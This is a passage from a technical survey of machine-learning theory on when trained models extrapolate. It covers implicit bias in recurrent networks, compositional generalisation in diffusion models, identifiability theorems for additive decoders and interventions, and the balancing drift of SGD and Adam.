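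In their main theorem, the student learns only the diagonal entries a_1, …, a_d of A, with all entries of B and C fixed at 1. The teacher's impulse response is d, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The student reproduces it if one diagonal entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

Suppose that the sequences have length 7 and the only training sequence is a 1 followed by six zeros. Fitting it requires

a_1⁶ + … + a_d⁶ = 1,

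which many settings satisfy. But the gradient for each entry is proportional to its fifth power. Starting from small values, the entries barely move until the largest one takes off and reaches 1, leaving the rest close to 0. Slutzky and colleagues call this *greedy low-rank learning*. The resulting A has nearly the lowest possible rank, or number of active directions, and the student extrapolates.

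Now add a second sequence with its 1 in the sixth place, labelled correctly by the teacher. Fitting it requires

a_1 + … + a_d = 1.

The gradient from this sequence is the same for every entry, however small, so the entries all grow together instead of one becoming much larger than the rest. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for some initial weights, gradient flow finds the extrapolating solution when trained on the first sequence alone but converges to a wrong one when the second is added, reaching zero loss in both cases. The second sequence rules out some wrong solutions, but it also changes the path of training, and the new path leads to one of the wrong solutions that remain.

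For sequences of length 7 and d = 8, the theorem's lower bound on the error is only about 0.001, and it may hold for only a tiny set of initial weights. The measured effects are larger. On a scale where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1, adding such sequences raised the error from 0.0013 to 0.050 in the theorem's setting, and from 0.19 to 16.6 when the student also learned B and C.

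Slutzky and colleagues also attacked an image classifier built from state space models by adding 5,000 subtly altered but correctly labelled images to a training set of 45,000. Accuracy on ten targeted test images fell from 90% to zero. This shows that a helpful implicit bias can depend on the particular training examples as well as on the algorithm. It does not show that ordinary data would have the same effect, because the researchers designed the added images to cause harm.

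### Why balance helps here and hurts in the diagonal model

The condition that makes recurrent networks extrapolate is very similar to the one that spoils the diagonal model, since in both cases training leads to a solution in which paired weights are equal. The outcomes differ partly because the tests differ. In a recurrent network with a diagonal A, each coordinate's entries in B and C affect the output only through their product, so entries of 2 and 0.5 give the same outputs as entries of 1 and 1 on sequences of any length. Balance therefore helps by ruling out negative products, like the one in the unbalanced student above, rather than by making the two entries equal in size.

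In the diagonal model, the division does matter because the intervention shuffles only the first stage. The same problem would appear in a recurrent network if someone shuffled the entries of B.

The other difference is that the theorems assume a teacher that is itself balanced and has a small state, so training favours solutions of the same kind as the correct one. If w\* were negative, a balanced student could not fit the data, because CB would be a sum of squares. In that case Cohen-Karlik and colleagues have to start from weights with B equal to minus the transpose of C. The later Cohen-Karlik paper also states that extrapolation requires both a teacher with a certain structure and an algorithm biased towards that structure.

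A preference for simple solutions therefore helps when the true mechanism is simple in the same sense. A low-rank solution is a reasonable guess for a system with few underlying factors. The balanced solution of the diagonal model is also simple, in that it has the minimum norm, but there is no reason to expect two independent mechanisms to be simple in that sense.

### Learning to combine concepts

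For image generators, the evidence comes mainly from experiments that withhold some combinations of labelled features. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on simple pictures of one object, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, with a binary label for each feature. Of the eight combinations, the training set contained only the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one feature. Of the four withheld combinations, three differ in one feature from the nearest training combination, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

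The model learned the training combinations first. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch (pass through the data), but the objects were mostly red until about the tenth. Around epoch 20, the model could produce blue objects for the withheld combinations one feature away from the training combinations, and around epoch 40 it could produce the small blue triangle.

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden appearance of the last combination by multiplication, since a picture is right only if all its features are. If each of n abilities has probability p of being learned at each step, the probability of having all of them after t steps is

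(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If the chance p of learning an ability at each step is 0.05, the chance of having learned it rises from 64% at step 20 to 87% at step 40, while the chance of having learned all three abilities in a combination rises from 26% to 66%. In the experiment, colour was the last feature to be learned, which delayed the whole combination. The order was broadly similar for photographs of faces, where the features were gender, smiling and hair colour.

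Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked more closely at when a model starts to combine features. They trained a model on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each, and withheld small blue ones. When asked for a small blue circle, the model at first produced something close to one of the training classes, and which one depended on whether colour or size changed the pixels more. Later in training, its outputs turned quite suddenly towards the correct combination.

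Around the time of this turn, the model could already produce the right image without an ordinary prompt. One method was to add or subtract the component for a concept, such as blue, inside the network. The other was to exaggerate the colour values in the prompt. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps, whereas ordinary prompts worked only from about 8,000 steps and in some runs never worked.

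The gap was much larger for faces. Changes to the model's internals began to produce women with hats, a combination withheld from training, at about 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still did not produce them after 2 million. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to vary the concepts separately and only later learns to connect prompts to that ability. As evidence, they showed that an earlier version of a network could produce the right images once they gave it the prompt-processing part of the finished network.

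These internal edits are the experiments' closest match to the interventions in the eye generator. They suggest that gradient training can produce usable separate controls without a loss term that encourages independence. Longer training also helped, whereas in the diagonal model it gradually degrades a good solution. But these models received labels for every feature, which the eye generator did not, and they started from random weights rather than from a solution that already extrapolated.

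Extrapolation depends heavily on the labels. Park and colleagues also trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. As they hid it more often, the triangles the model produced when prompted for blue ones turned purple and then red. The simplest rule that fit the data had changed from "colour and shape vary separately" to "triangles are red". A preference for simple rules can therefore produce the correct combination or a wrong one, depending on which rule is simplest for the training data.

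Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, used the coloured shapes again to find out which parts of the training set-up help a model learn withheld combinations. They compared a diffusion transformer, which learned the combinations, with MaskGIT, which struggled. MaskGIT fills in missing pieces of an image by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. They then changed one difference between the models at a time. Neither the method of encoding images into pieces nor training by filling in missing pieces made much difference to the final result. Results improved greatly when they replaced MaskGIT's choice among discrete tokens with a prediction of continuous values.

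Incomplete labels again hurt extrapolation. When Farid and colleagues dropped each feature from the labels 10% of the time, the diffusion model failed on several unseen combinations. Gradient training alone is therefore not enough to ensure extrapolation, which can also depend on the loss function and the labels. None of these three studies isolates the effect of SGD's noise, so they cannot show that SGD in particular is responsible for the extrapolation.

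More recent work supports the idea that trained models have learned more than ordinary prompts bring out. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) recovers unseen combinations from pretrained diffusion models. Its method finds regions of high probability the model has learned, treats each as a small model of one concept, and multiplies these together to guide image generation. The method assumes that the individual features are already known and only their combination is new.

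### Training or architecture?

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly on a finite dataset would never produce anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with this puzzle. Given a noisy image x, the best possible guess at the clean image is

Σ w_i(x) · (training image i),

where w_i(x) is the probability that x came from training image i. As the noise decreases during generation, the weights concentrate on a single training image, and the model ends up reproducing it. Any originality must therefore come from a failure to reach the minimum.

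The theorems for the recurrent networks, by contrast, apply when training reaches zero loss. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) argue more generally that the usual account of implicit bias, in which training selects a good solution among those that fit the data perfectly, does not carry over directly to generative models trained on finite data.

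Kamb and Ganguli attribute the useful failure to two properties of convolutional networks. These are *locality*, where each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the input, and *translation equivariance*, where shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They derive the best denoiser that has both properties. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch in the training images and averages the central pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches. Different parts of a picture can then follow different training images, producing a mosaic of patches.

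Suppose the training set contains only an all-black image and an all-white one. The unrestricted denoiser can generate only those two images. The local denoiser, with patches of 3 × 3 pixels, can generate a vast number of black-and-white patterns, in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

The formula involves no gradient descent, but it closely predicts individual images from trained networks. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the networks the same initial noise and compared the results on four standard image datasets. The median r², for which 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted architecture on each dataset. However, they had to measure trained networks to set the patch size at each stage of generation. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with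 0.48 for the formula that only reproduces training images.

This result implies that much of the extrapolation comes from the architecture rather than the optimiser. Any training method that closely approximated the best local, equivariant denoiser would produce nearly the same images. Gradient descent has to find such an approximation, but it does not need to favour solutions that extrapolate.

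Some of the new images are also wrong. The trained networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula reproduced these mistakes. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so distant parts of the image become legs without any information about how many the image already has. This kind of novelty is weaker than extrapolation, because a model that had learned how trousers are made would give them two legs.

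Architecture does not explain everything, however. One of the networks Kamb and Ganguli tested, a U-Net, can use the whole image at every step, but it still relied on small patches in the late stages. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that this locality comes from the statistics of the images. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* notes that models with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data, which also suggests that no single architecture is responsible.

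Other work gives a larger role to the training process. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) credits "implicit dynamical regularization", meaning that the training dynamics restrain memorisation. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studies diffusion models on artificial data built from nested rules, and finds that the models learn the rules level by level. Its theory predicts that models trained on limited data produce samples that are coherent only over short distances, and that these distances grow with training time and the number of examples. Experiments on web text and photographs confirmed the prediction. The length of training can therefore affect what a model can combine, even if the choice between SGD and another optimiser does not.

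The question remains open for the most widely used architectures. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch-based account to diffusion models of discrete symbols, and attributes their creativity to diffusion dynamics and architectural design. It analyses only local, translation-equivariant networks and leaves attention to future work.

Even when training reliably leads to the same solution, that solution may not capture the true mechanism. Earlier researchers had found that two diffusion models trained on separate, large enough sets of face photographs produce almost identical images from the same noise. Maillard and Goldt analyse this in a linear model, using data that vary equally in every direction except one, the main hidden factor, along which they vary more. The two models become similar once the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions,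 but they recover the hidden factor only when the number of examples per dimension exceeds 1/β², where β is the factor's strength. If β is 0.5, they need more than four examples per dimension. With two, they already produce fairly similar outputs but have not found the hidden factor.

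## The view that data and architecture decide, not the optimiser

On a third view, the main obstacle to extrapolation is a lack of information. If the training data and the architecture allow several mechanisms, any optimiser's choice between them is a guess. In Maillard and Goldt's linear example, separately trained models come out similar, but with too few training examples they all miss the hidden factor.

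In the four-coordinate diagonal model, the true pair and the pair with its stages swapped fit the same data but respond differently to interventions. A training method that starts from the same weights would end with the same model whichever pair generated the data, so no method can be right in both cases. A test for independent mechanisms can't distinguish the pairs, because both have a generic ratio of 1.

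Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, prove a similar result for a prediction task. An action, such as choosing the dose of a drug, changes a hidden state, which in turn affects an outcome. They show that two models of this kind can give the same average outcome for every action in the training range but different outcomes beyond it. Fitting a curve of outcome against action, by any method, is therefore not enough to predict the effects of actions outside that range.

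Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, describe two ways to avoid learning the wrong mechanisms. One is to restrict the decoder so that it cannot express them. The other is to restrict the hidden variables or add structure to them, for example by observing interventions.

### Restricting the decoder

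Lachapelle and colleagues restrict the decoder. They study images that are sums of separate parts, such as pictures of two balls that never overlap. If z₁ and z₂ are the heights of the balls, an *additive decoder* has the form

x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂),

where f₁ draws one ball and f₂ the other. An encoder and a decoder learn to reconstruct the images without any labels.

Their theorem assumes that the true and learned decoders are both additive, smooth and invertible, that each part is invertible by itself, and that the code has the right number of dimensions. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, a single connected region of heights in the training set, and a true decoder that is "sufficiently nonlinear". Under these conditions, each learned code describes exactly one ball, although it may measure the height on a distorted scale. The theorem allows the two heights to be correlated, which many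 earlier theorems did not.

The proof compares the true heights with the learned codes, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Because the learned decoder is a sum, the effect of changing ẑ₁ does not depend on ẑ₂, so the mixed second derivative of the image is zero. By the chain rule, this means that

Σᵢ [ fᵢ′ · ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ + fᵢ″ · (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) ] = 0.

Each fᵢ′ and fᵢ″ is a list with one entry per pixel value. "Sufficiently nonlinear" means that the four lists are linearly independent, so they can add up to zero only if every factor multiplying them is zero. In particular,

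(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) = 0,

which means that at any given point each true height depends on only one of the codes. The connected region ensures that the same code goes with the same ball everywhere.

If the decoder is linear, fᵢ″ is zero and this condition disappears. Any invertible mixture of the two codes then works equally well. The diagonal model and the eye generator are both linear, so the theorem does not cover them.

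Each part of the learned decoder matches the corresponding part of the true one up to a constant, and the constants cancel when the parts are added. The decoder is therefore also right for pairs of heights that never occurred together in training, which Lachapelle and colleagues call *Cartesian-product extrapolation*. They trained decoders on images in which the two balls were never both in the upper half. The additive decoder could generate images with both balls there, but an ordinary decoder could not.

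Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very little error, but the additive decoder's codes matched the true heights more closely, averaging 91.5 out of 100 against 70.6 for the ordinary decoder. On images with both balls high, the additive decoder scored 89.5 and the ordinary one 73.7.

Separating the hidden variables is not enough for extrapolation. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that a decoder can keep the two balls perfectly separate on the training images and still fail outside them. The sum structure carries the result over to new combinations. It also limits what the decoder can draw, since an image of one ball passing behind another is not a sum of two pictures.

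Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow objects to hide one another. Their models have the form

x = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)),

where φ₁ and φ₂ draw the two objects and C combines the drawings, for example by placing one in front of the other. In other respects their problem is easier. The model receives the true position, shape, size and colour of each object, and the researchers build the correct C into it.

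They prove that a model that fits the training images perfectly is also correct on every new combination if two main conditions hold. The training set must cover the full range of properties for each object, and it must show enough of each object despite overlaps between objects. The theorem also requires smooth functions and one starting point where the true and learned drawings agree.

The proof reconstructs each drawing function from its slopes. When an object's properties change slightly, the image changes by the product of two factors: how the properties affect the drawing, and how the drawing affects the image. The second factor comes from C. Dividing it out, where possible, leaves the first, and adding up small changes from the starting point gives the whole function. This fails for a hidden pixel, because changes to it never reach the image. The training set must therefore show the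 same background object with the front object in different places, so that every background pixel is visible at least once.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on pictures of two simple shapes. In the main training set, one shape varied freely while the other was limited to very few fixed configurations. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.948 (1 is perfect) on new images of the training kind, but −0.5 over all combinations, which is worse than always producing the average image. A network with the two-part structure and a similar number of parameters scored 0.957 on the first test and 0.951 on the second. The ordinary network reached 0.931 when it trained on random combinations, so its earlier failure was not simply due to being too weak.

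Breaking the conditions lowered the two-part network's score. Leaving a gap in the positions of one shape reduced it to 0.895, with the errors concentrated in the gap. The score fell to 0.589 when the two shapes were always so similar that part of the background shape was never visible.

### Adding labels and interventions

Data from interventions can partly replace restrictions on the decoder. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the true and learned decoders are polynomials of the same known degree. It also assumes that different settings of the hidden variables always give different data, and that the variables can move in every direction. Under these assumptions, perfect reconstruction recovers the hidden variables up to an affine transformation (a linear mixture plus a constant).

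For example, with one hidden variable z and a quadratic decoder, the learned code ẑ and its square ẑ² must both be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain a z⁴ term, so ẑ can only be a linear function of z.

With several hidden variables, the codes may still be mixtures of them. Ahuja and colleagues add data from an intervention that holds one variable at a fixed value, and require one code to stay constant on those data. If that code mixed in any other variable, it would vary too, so it must depend only on the fixed variable, which it recovers up to shift and scale. The method works even if the fixed variable and its value are unknown. One such intervention per variable is enough to separate them all. For decoders that are not polynomials, the method requires many interventions on each variable and recovers the variables only approximately.

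These interventions have a different role from those in the eye generator. Besserve and colleagues want to predict the effects of interventions, and their framework excludes fixing a variable. Ahuja and colleagues use interventions that fix a variable as training data, and these are informative because they remove variation. However, their theorems cover only the recovery of hidden variables, and predicting the effect of a new intervention requires further assumptions.

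In biology, for example, researchers can switch off single genes in cells, but there are too many combinations to test them all. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) predicts the effects of untested combinations by assuming that each perturbation shifts a hidden state by a fixed amount and that these shifts add up. A decoder then turns the hidden state into measurements.

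The theory assumes a smooth, invertible decoder and a hidden state of known dimension, with a Gaussian distribution that has the same spread in every direction. Suppose that the control cells have mean zero and perturbation e shifts the mean by m_e. The log density of the hidden state z under the perturbation, minus its log density in the control cells, is

m_e · z − |m_e|²/2.

Now suppose that a second model fits all the data equally well, with shifts n_e, and let h(z) be its hidden state when the first model has state z. Switching between models changes the densities by a factor, but this factor is the same under every perturbation and cancels in the difference. So for every perturbation in the training data,

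n_e · h(z) − |n_e|²/2 = m_e · z − |m_e|²/2.

Each perturbation gives one linear equation for h(z). If there are as many linearly independent shifts as the hidden state has dimensions, the equations determine h, and it is affine. Since h also maps one standard Gaussian to another, it can only be a rotation or a reflection.

This difference between models does not change their predictions for a new perturbation whose label is a linear combination of training labels (all measured relative to the control). In both models, the new shift is the same combination of the training shifts, so it is rotated in the same way as they are, and the decoder undoes the rotation. Data from control cells and single knockouts (experiments that switch off one gene) therefore determine the results of all double knockouts of the same genes, provided that the effects add.

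Identifying the hidden state does not guarantee extrapolation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with a two-dimensional hidden state and three genes, in which knockouts of the first two genes shift the state by (1, 0) and (0, 1). These two experiments identify the hidden state but do not show the effect of knocking out the third gene, even though its true shift, (1, 1), is the sum of the other two. Accurate outside knowledge of how the third gene relates to the first two can fill this gap.

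Yi and colleagues show that the same difference of log densities, which they call the *attribute potential*, underlies a family of such theorems. Two models that agree under the observed conditions also agree under a new one if and only if their potentials still match there. The potentials are guaranteed to match only if the model ties the effects of unseen labels to those of observed ones.

The independence of mechanisms allows extrapolation to combined interventions even when the causal variables are hidden. If two interventions change different mechanisms and leave the rest alone, the potential of the combined intervention is the sum of the separate ones, so models that agree on each intervention must also agree on the combination. Yi and colleagues extend this to interventions that interact. Ten interventions, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. If only pairs of interventions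 interact, data from 56 conditions (the control, the ten single interventions and the 45 pairs) determine the rest.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) also extrapolates to new combinations by identifying the separate interactions. To identify them, it assumes that random noise enters different interactions in different ways, and it gives an example that cannot be identified without this assumption.

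Which differences are harmless depends on the interventions of interest. Saengkyongam and colleagues need to recover the hidden state Z only up to an affine transformation. They assume that the action A shifts it linearly,

Z = MA + V,

where V is random variation that can take any value. Because of V, the training data can already include the kinds of hidden state that a new action would produce, only less often. Their method first estimates M and V, and then the effect ℓ of the hidden state on the outcome, while allowing for the possibility that V is correlated with other influences on the outcome. The prediction for a new action a is the average of ℓ(Ma + V). An affine transformation of the hidden state leaves the action's effect linear, so the same method still works. To find a suitable representation, they train an encoder whose average code is a linear function of the action.

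The same freedom would be very harmful in the diagonal model, because interventions there shuffle individual coordinates of a stage. Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening only on the action, since they regard direct interventions on hidden variables as ill-defined. Besserve and colleagues do intervene on a hidden stage, so they need a stronger form of identification.

### A second environment in the diagonal model

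None of these theorems covers the diagonal model, but a short calculation shows how intervened data would affect it. Suppose the training data come from two environments, the original process and the process under the intervention g = 2, and each example is labelled with its environment. The model uses the same a and b for both environments, but shuffles b in the known way for the second.

The original products are (1, 2, 2, 4), and the products under g = 2 are (1, 4, 1, 4). Both contain the same a, so dividing the second by the first cancels it and leaves the ratio of b₂ₖ to bₖ, with the index taken modulo 5:

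b₂/b₁ = 1, b₄/b₂ = 2, b₁/b₃ = 1/2, b₃/b₄ = 1.

These ratios link b₁ to b₂, b₂ to b₄, b₄ to b₃, and b₃ back to b₁, so they determine b up to an overall scale, which does not matter. The first stage must be proportional to (1, 1, 2, 2), and the original products then give a. The second environment also rules out the model with its stages swapped, which gives (2, 2, 2, 2) when g = 2.

SGD's noise does not disappear, but it has much less room to do damage. In the original environment, each step shrinks the imbalance aₖ² − bₖ² of every coordinate. In the second environment, aₖ is paired with b₂ₖ instead. Added up over all the coordinates, both give the same total,

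(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²) − (b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + b₄²).

If the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, each step near the solution set multiplies this total by about 1 − 4r²σ² on average. The drift therefore rescales a and b until their sums of squares are equal. Any other movement towards the old balanced solution now raises the loss, so the gradient pushes the weights back. At small learning rates, this push is much stronger than the drift because it is proportional to r rather than r². Small fluctuations remain, but the weights no longer drift steadily towards the wrong mechanisms.

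Some second environments are less informative. The intervention g = 4 swaps b₁ with b₄ and b₂ with b₃. The data then determine the ratio within each pair, but each pair has its own free scale because nothing connects the two. By the same calculation, SGD drifts until the squares of a and b have equal sums within each pair. In the original example, where a = (1, 2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 1, 2, 2), both sums are already 5 in each pair at the correct solution, so the drift happens to do no harm.

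The result changes if the true second stage is a = (1, 2, 2, 1) and b stays the same. The true stages are still uncorrelated, with a generic ratio of 1, and the products are (1, 2, 4, 2). In the first pair (coordinates 1 and 4), the sum of squares is 2 for a and 5 for b. In the second pair (coordinates 2 and 3), it is 8 for a and 5 for b. The drift therefore shrinks b in the first pair and enlarges it in the second, so the two scales end up differing by a factor of √2. The table compares this outcome with SGD's balanced solution for the original environment alone.

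| Intervention | Truth | Trained on original only | Trained on original and g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 1, 2, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 2 |
| g = 2 | 1, 4, 2, 2 | 1.41, 2, 2, 2.83 | 1.41, 2.83, 1.41, 2.83 |
| g = 3 | 2, 2, 4, 1 | 2, 1.41, 2.83, 2 | 2.83, 1.41, 2.83, 1.41 |
| g = 4 | 2, 4, 2, 1 | 1.41, 2.83, 2.83, 1.41 | 2, 4, 2, 1 |

The extra environment corrects the predictions for g = 4, but every prediction for g = 2 and g = 3 is still wrong by a factor of √2. The squared errors for these two unseen interventions total about 5.1, compared with 7.6 for the model that saw only the original environment.

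In general, the number of free scales equals the number of separate loops that the intervention makes among the coordinates. When d = 7, g = 3 connects all six coordinates in one loop, g = 2 makes two loops, and g = 6 makes three. An intervention that connects separate loops would reduce the number of free scales, but more data from one that leaves them separate would not.

The labels must also identify which intervention produced the data. Suppose they only distinguish the environments, and the model learns a separate first stage for each. The data then determine the ratio between the two first stages in each coordinate, but each coordinate keeps its own free scale, as it did with one environment. So the second environment removes the harmful freedom only because the model is given the relation between the two first stages.

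### What the theorems leave to training

Supporters of the first view can accept all these theorems and still hold that the optimiser matters. The theorems apply to models that fit perfectly under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, the theorems do not determine which of the remaining solutions training will reach. When g = 4, for example, the data leave two scales free, and SGD's noise determines the ratio between them. Gradient flow would settle on a ratio that depends on the starting weights.

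In practice, the conditions usually fail. Lachapelle and colleagues note that common decoders for separating objects are not additive, because the objects compete for each pixel. Wiedemer and colleagues assume that the rule for combining components is known in advance, and acknowledge that this is not true for language. The eye generator has neither labels nor a second environment, and its architecture does not constrain either kernel.

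Wiedemer and colleagues also report a network that did better than their theorem can explain. When they let each object's drawing include transparency, no training set could meet the condition on hidden pixels, because changes to a fully transparent pixel do not affect the image. This network still scored 0.979 over all combinations, higher than the version that met the conditions. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Something else, perhaps the network's structure or the implicit bias of training, led to a good solution, and the experiment does not show which.

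Wiedemer and colleagues also say that their guarantee holds only if a model matches the training distribution exactly, and they leave bounds for imperfect models to future work. A nearly perfect fit is not always enough, since Cohen-Karlik and colleagues describe recurrent networks with tiny training losses but unlimited errors on longer sequences. Von Kügelgen and colleagues met a related problem in simulations. Their model inferred the right hidden distribution for a new perturbation, but most of that distribution lay outside the region covered by the training data, where the decoder was inaccurate. The theory avoids this problem because a Gaussian covers the whole space, unlike a finite sample.

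But the existence of these gaps does not mean that gradient training would fill them well. Wiedemer and colleagues' ordinary network fitted its training images closely and still scored −0.5 over all combinations, so any implicit bias in its training did not make up for the lack of the right structure. Their experiments varied the architecture and the training images but did not compare optimisers, so we cannot tell from them how much a different optimiser would have changed the result.

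## Does the drift happen in real networks?

No real network is as simple as the two-number model, which has a single product and a squared error. But the drift is not specific to that model, because Ziyin and colleagues derived it from symmetry alone. Their *law of balance* covers any two groups of weights, u and w, with a rescaling symmetry, such as the weights into and out of a hidden ReLU unit.

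### The law of balance

The law is

d/dt (|u|² − |w|²) = T (N_u − N_w),

where |u|² is the sum of the squared weights in u, and T is the learning rate divided by the batch size. N_u measures how much the gradient for u varies from one training example to the next (its variance, added up over the weights in u). The group with the noisier gradient therefore grows relative to the other. This tends to restore balance, because the gradient for u grows with w. If w is large and u is small, u has the noisier gradient.

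The difference |u|² − |w|² does not wander up and down, even though minibatch noise is random. If a single step changes u by Δu, then |u|² changes by 2u·Δu + |Δu|², and the same goes for w. Rescaling the weights never changes the loss on any example, so u·Δu and w·Δw are equal for every minibatch and cancel in the difference. Only |Δu|² − |Δw|² remains, and it depends on the sizes of the steps, not their signs.

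When u and w are single numbers, the law becomes

d/dt |u² − w²| = −T · Var(g) · |u² − w²|,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product uw. The imbalance therefore decays exponentially. For the squared error in the two-number model, Var(g) is 4σ², and the law gives the same factor per step as before, 1 − 4r²σ².

Ziyin and colleagues compared three training methods on the loss (uwx − y)², where y equals x plus noise. Gradient descent without noise kept u² − w² constant, while SGD reduced it to zero, which balanced the weights. When they added independent Gaussian noise to the gradient descent steps, u² − w² grew without limit. Minibatch noise balances the weights because it has the same symmetry as the loss, a symmetry the Gaussian noise lacks.

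With more than one weight on each side, the law balances the gradient noise but not necessarily the weights. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units to reproduce its 20 inputs, using noisy targets. The gradient noise in the two layers balanced exactly, but the sizes of the weights balanced only approximately.

### Other symmetries

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the law to a wider family of symmetries. Each symmetry gives a line of parameter settings with the same loss. The paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, each line has exactly one point where the noise balances, and that SGD drifts towards this point from either side. Gradient flow has no preferred point on the line.

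The preferred point can be infinitely far away. If a network normalises the output of a layer, multiplying all the layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the network's output. Every gradient step is then at right angles to the weight vector, so each step makes that vector slightly longer.

Only some symmetries produce drift. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a general condition under which training breaks a continuous symmetry. Rescaling usually meets this condition, but a pure rotation of the weights does not.

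The most relevant case for extrapolation is a linear network with two layers, UW, because any invertible matrix can be inserted between the layers and undone. At a perfect fit, the noise balances when

W Σ_x Wᵀ = Uᵀ Σ_ε U,

where Σ_x and Σ_ε are the covariances of the inputs and of the noise in the targets, both scaled to have trace 1. The left side shows which hidden directions the first layer drives strongly, and the right side shows which ones the second layer relies on, weighted by the noise. SGD makes the two match. This is the matrix version of a = b, and two unrelated mechanisms would have no reason to match in this way.

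### Balancing without minibatch noise

Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also balances the two-number model. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that decay alone does not restore balance between paired matrices, because it shrinks both by the same factor. The two-number model becomes more balanced when the gradient then repairs the fit. If a = 2 and b = 0.5, and decay shrinks both by 10%, they become 1.8 and 0.45, and their ratio is still 4. Gradient flow then restores the product to 1 by adding the same amount to a² and b², which gives about 1.83 and 0.55, a ratio of about 3.3.

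So weight decay can spoil extrapolation in the diagonal model even when every training step uses the whole dataset. In larger models, weight decay and noise have different effects. For linear networks, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) find that weight decay always makes the layers equal in size, whereas SGD does so only for some data distributions. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that combining the two gives a result between balanced weights and balanced gradient noise.

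Large steps also reduce the imbalance, as Hofmann found, because they make the weights oscillate. This happens at the "edge of stability", where the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) shows that the imbalance stops shrinking once the weights reach a region flat enough for the oscillation to stop. At ordinary learning rates, this mechanism therefore removes only extreme imbalances. For example, with the loss ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1, any imbalance up to about 19.9 can remain, so the pair a = 4, b = 0.25 would not move.

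*Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a similar effect in ReLU networks. With very small steps, the difference in size between neighbouring layers changed by less than 0.003%. With larger steps, the total change grew as a power of the learning rate.

### Measurements in standard networks

*Transformative or Conservative?* measures the drift directly in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The researchers trained it with SGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tracked the imbalance between the kernels in its first residual block. Over 50 steps, the imbalance changed in proportion to the square of the learning rate, as the theory predicts. A small transformer trained on film reviews behaved the same way.

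So the drift exists outside toy models, but 50 steps are far too few to show where it leads. The paper presents the result as evidence that SGD approximately conserves the imbalance. It also proves that, if the gradients stay bounded, the expected total change in the imbalance has an upper bound proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates. If the learning rate falls as one over the number of steps, this sum stays finite however long training lasts. Lowering the learning rate during training can therefore stop the drift before it reaches balance.

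Trained networks are often unbalanced. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* finds that scale imbalance between paired matrices arises naturally in transformers trained from scratch and in publicly available models. So training does not always equalise the weights, although the gradient noise could still be balanced.

### Adam and other optimisers

Most researchers train generative models with Adam, not plain SGD. The simplified Adam discussed earlier, which uses only the sign of each gradient, has no drift in the two-number model. Full Adam divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes, which affects whether it drifts.

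Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, study what Adam does after it reaches the solution set. They assume that its running average is very long when the learning rate is small. Under this assumption, Adam also drifts, over a number of steps proportional to one over the squared learning rate. If the targets contain random errors, SGD drifts towards solutions where the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight is low, while Adam drifts towards solutions where the sum of the square roots of these curvatures is low.

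Li and colleagues' result can be applied to the two-number model, which they do not discuss. The curvatures on the solution set are 2b² and 2a², so SGD minimises a² + b² and Adam minimises a + b. When the product ab is fixed, both sums are lowest at a = b. The diagonal model is many copies of this problem, so Adam drifts to the same wrong solution as SGD.

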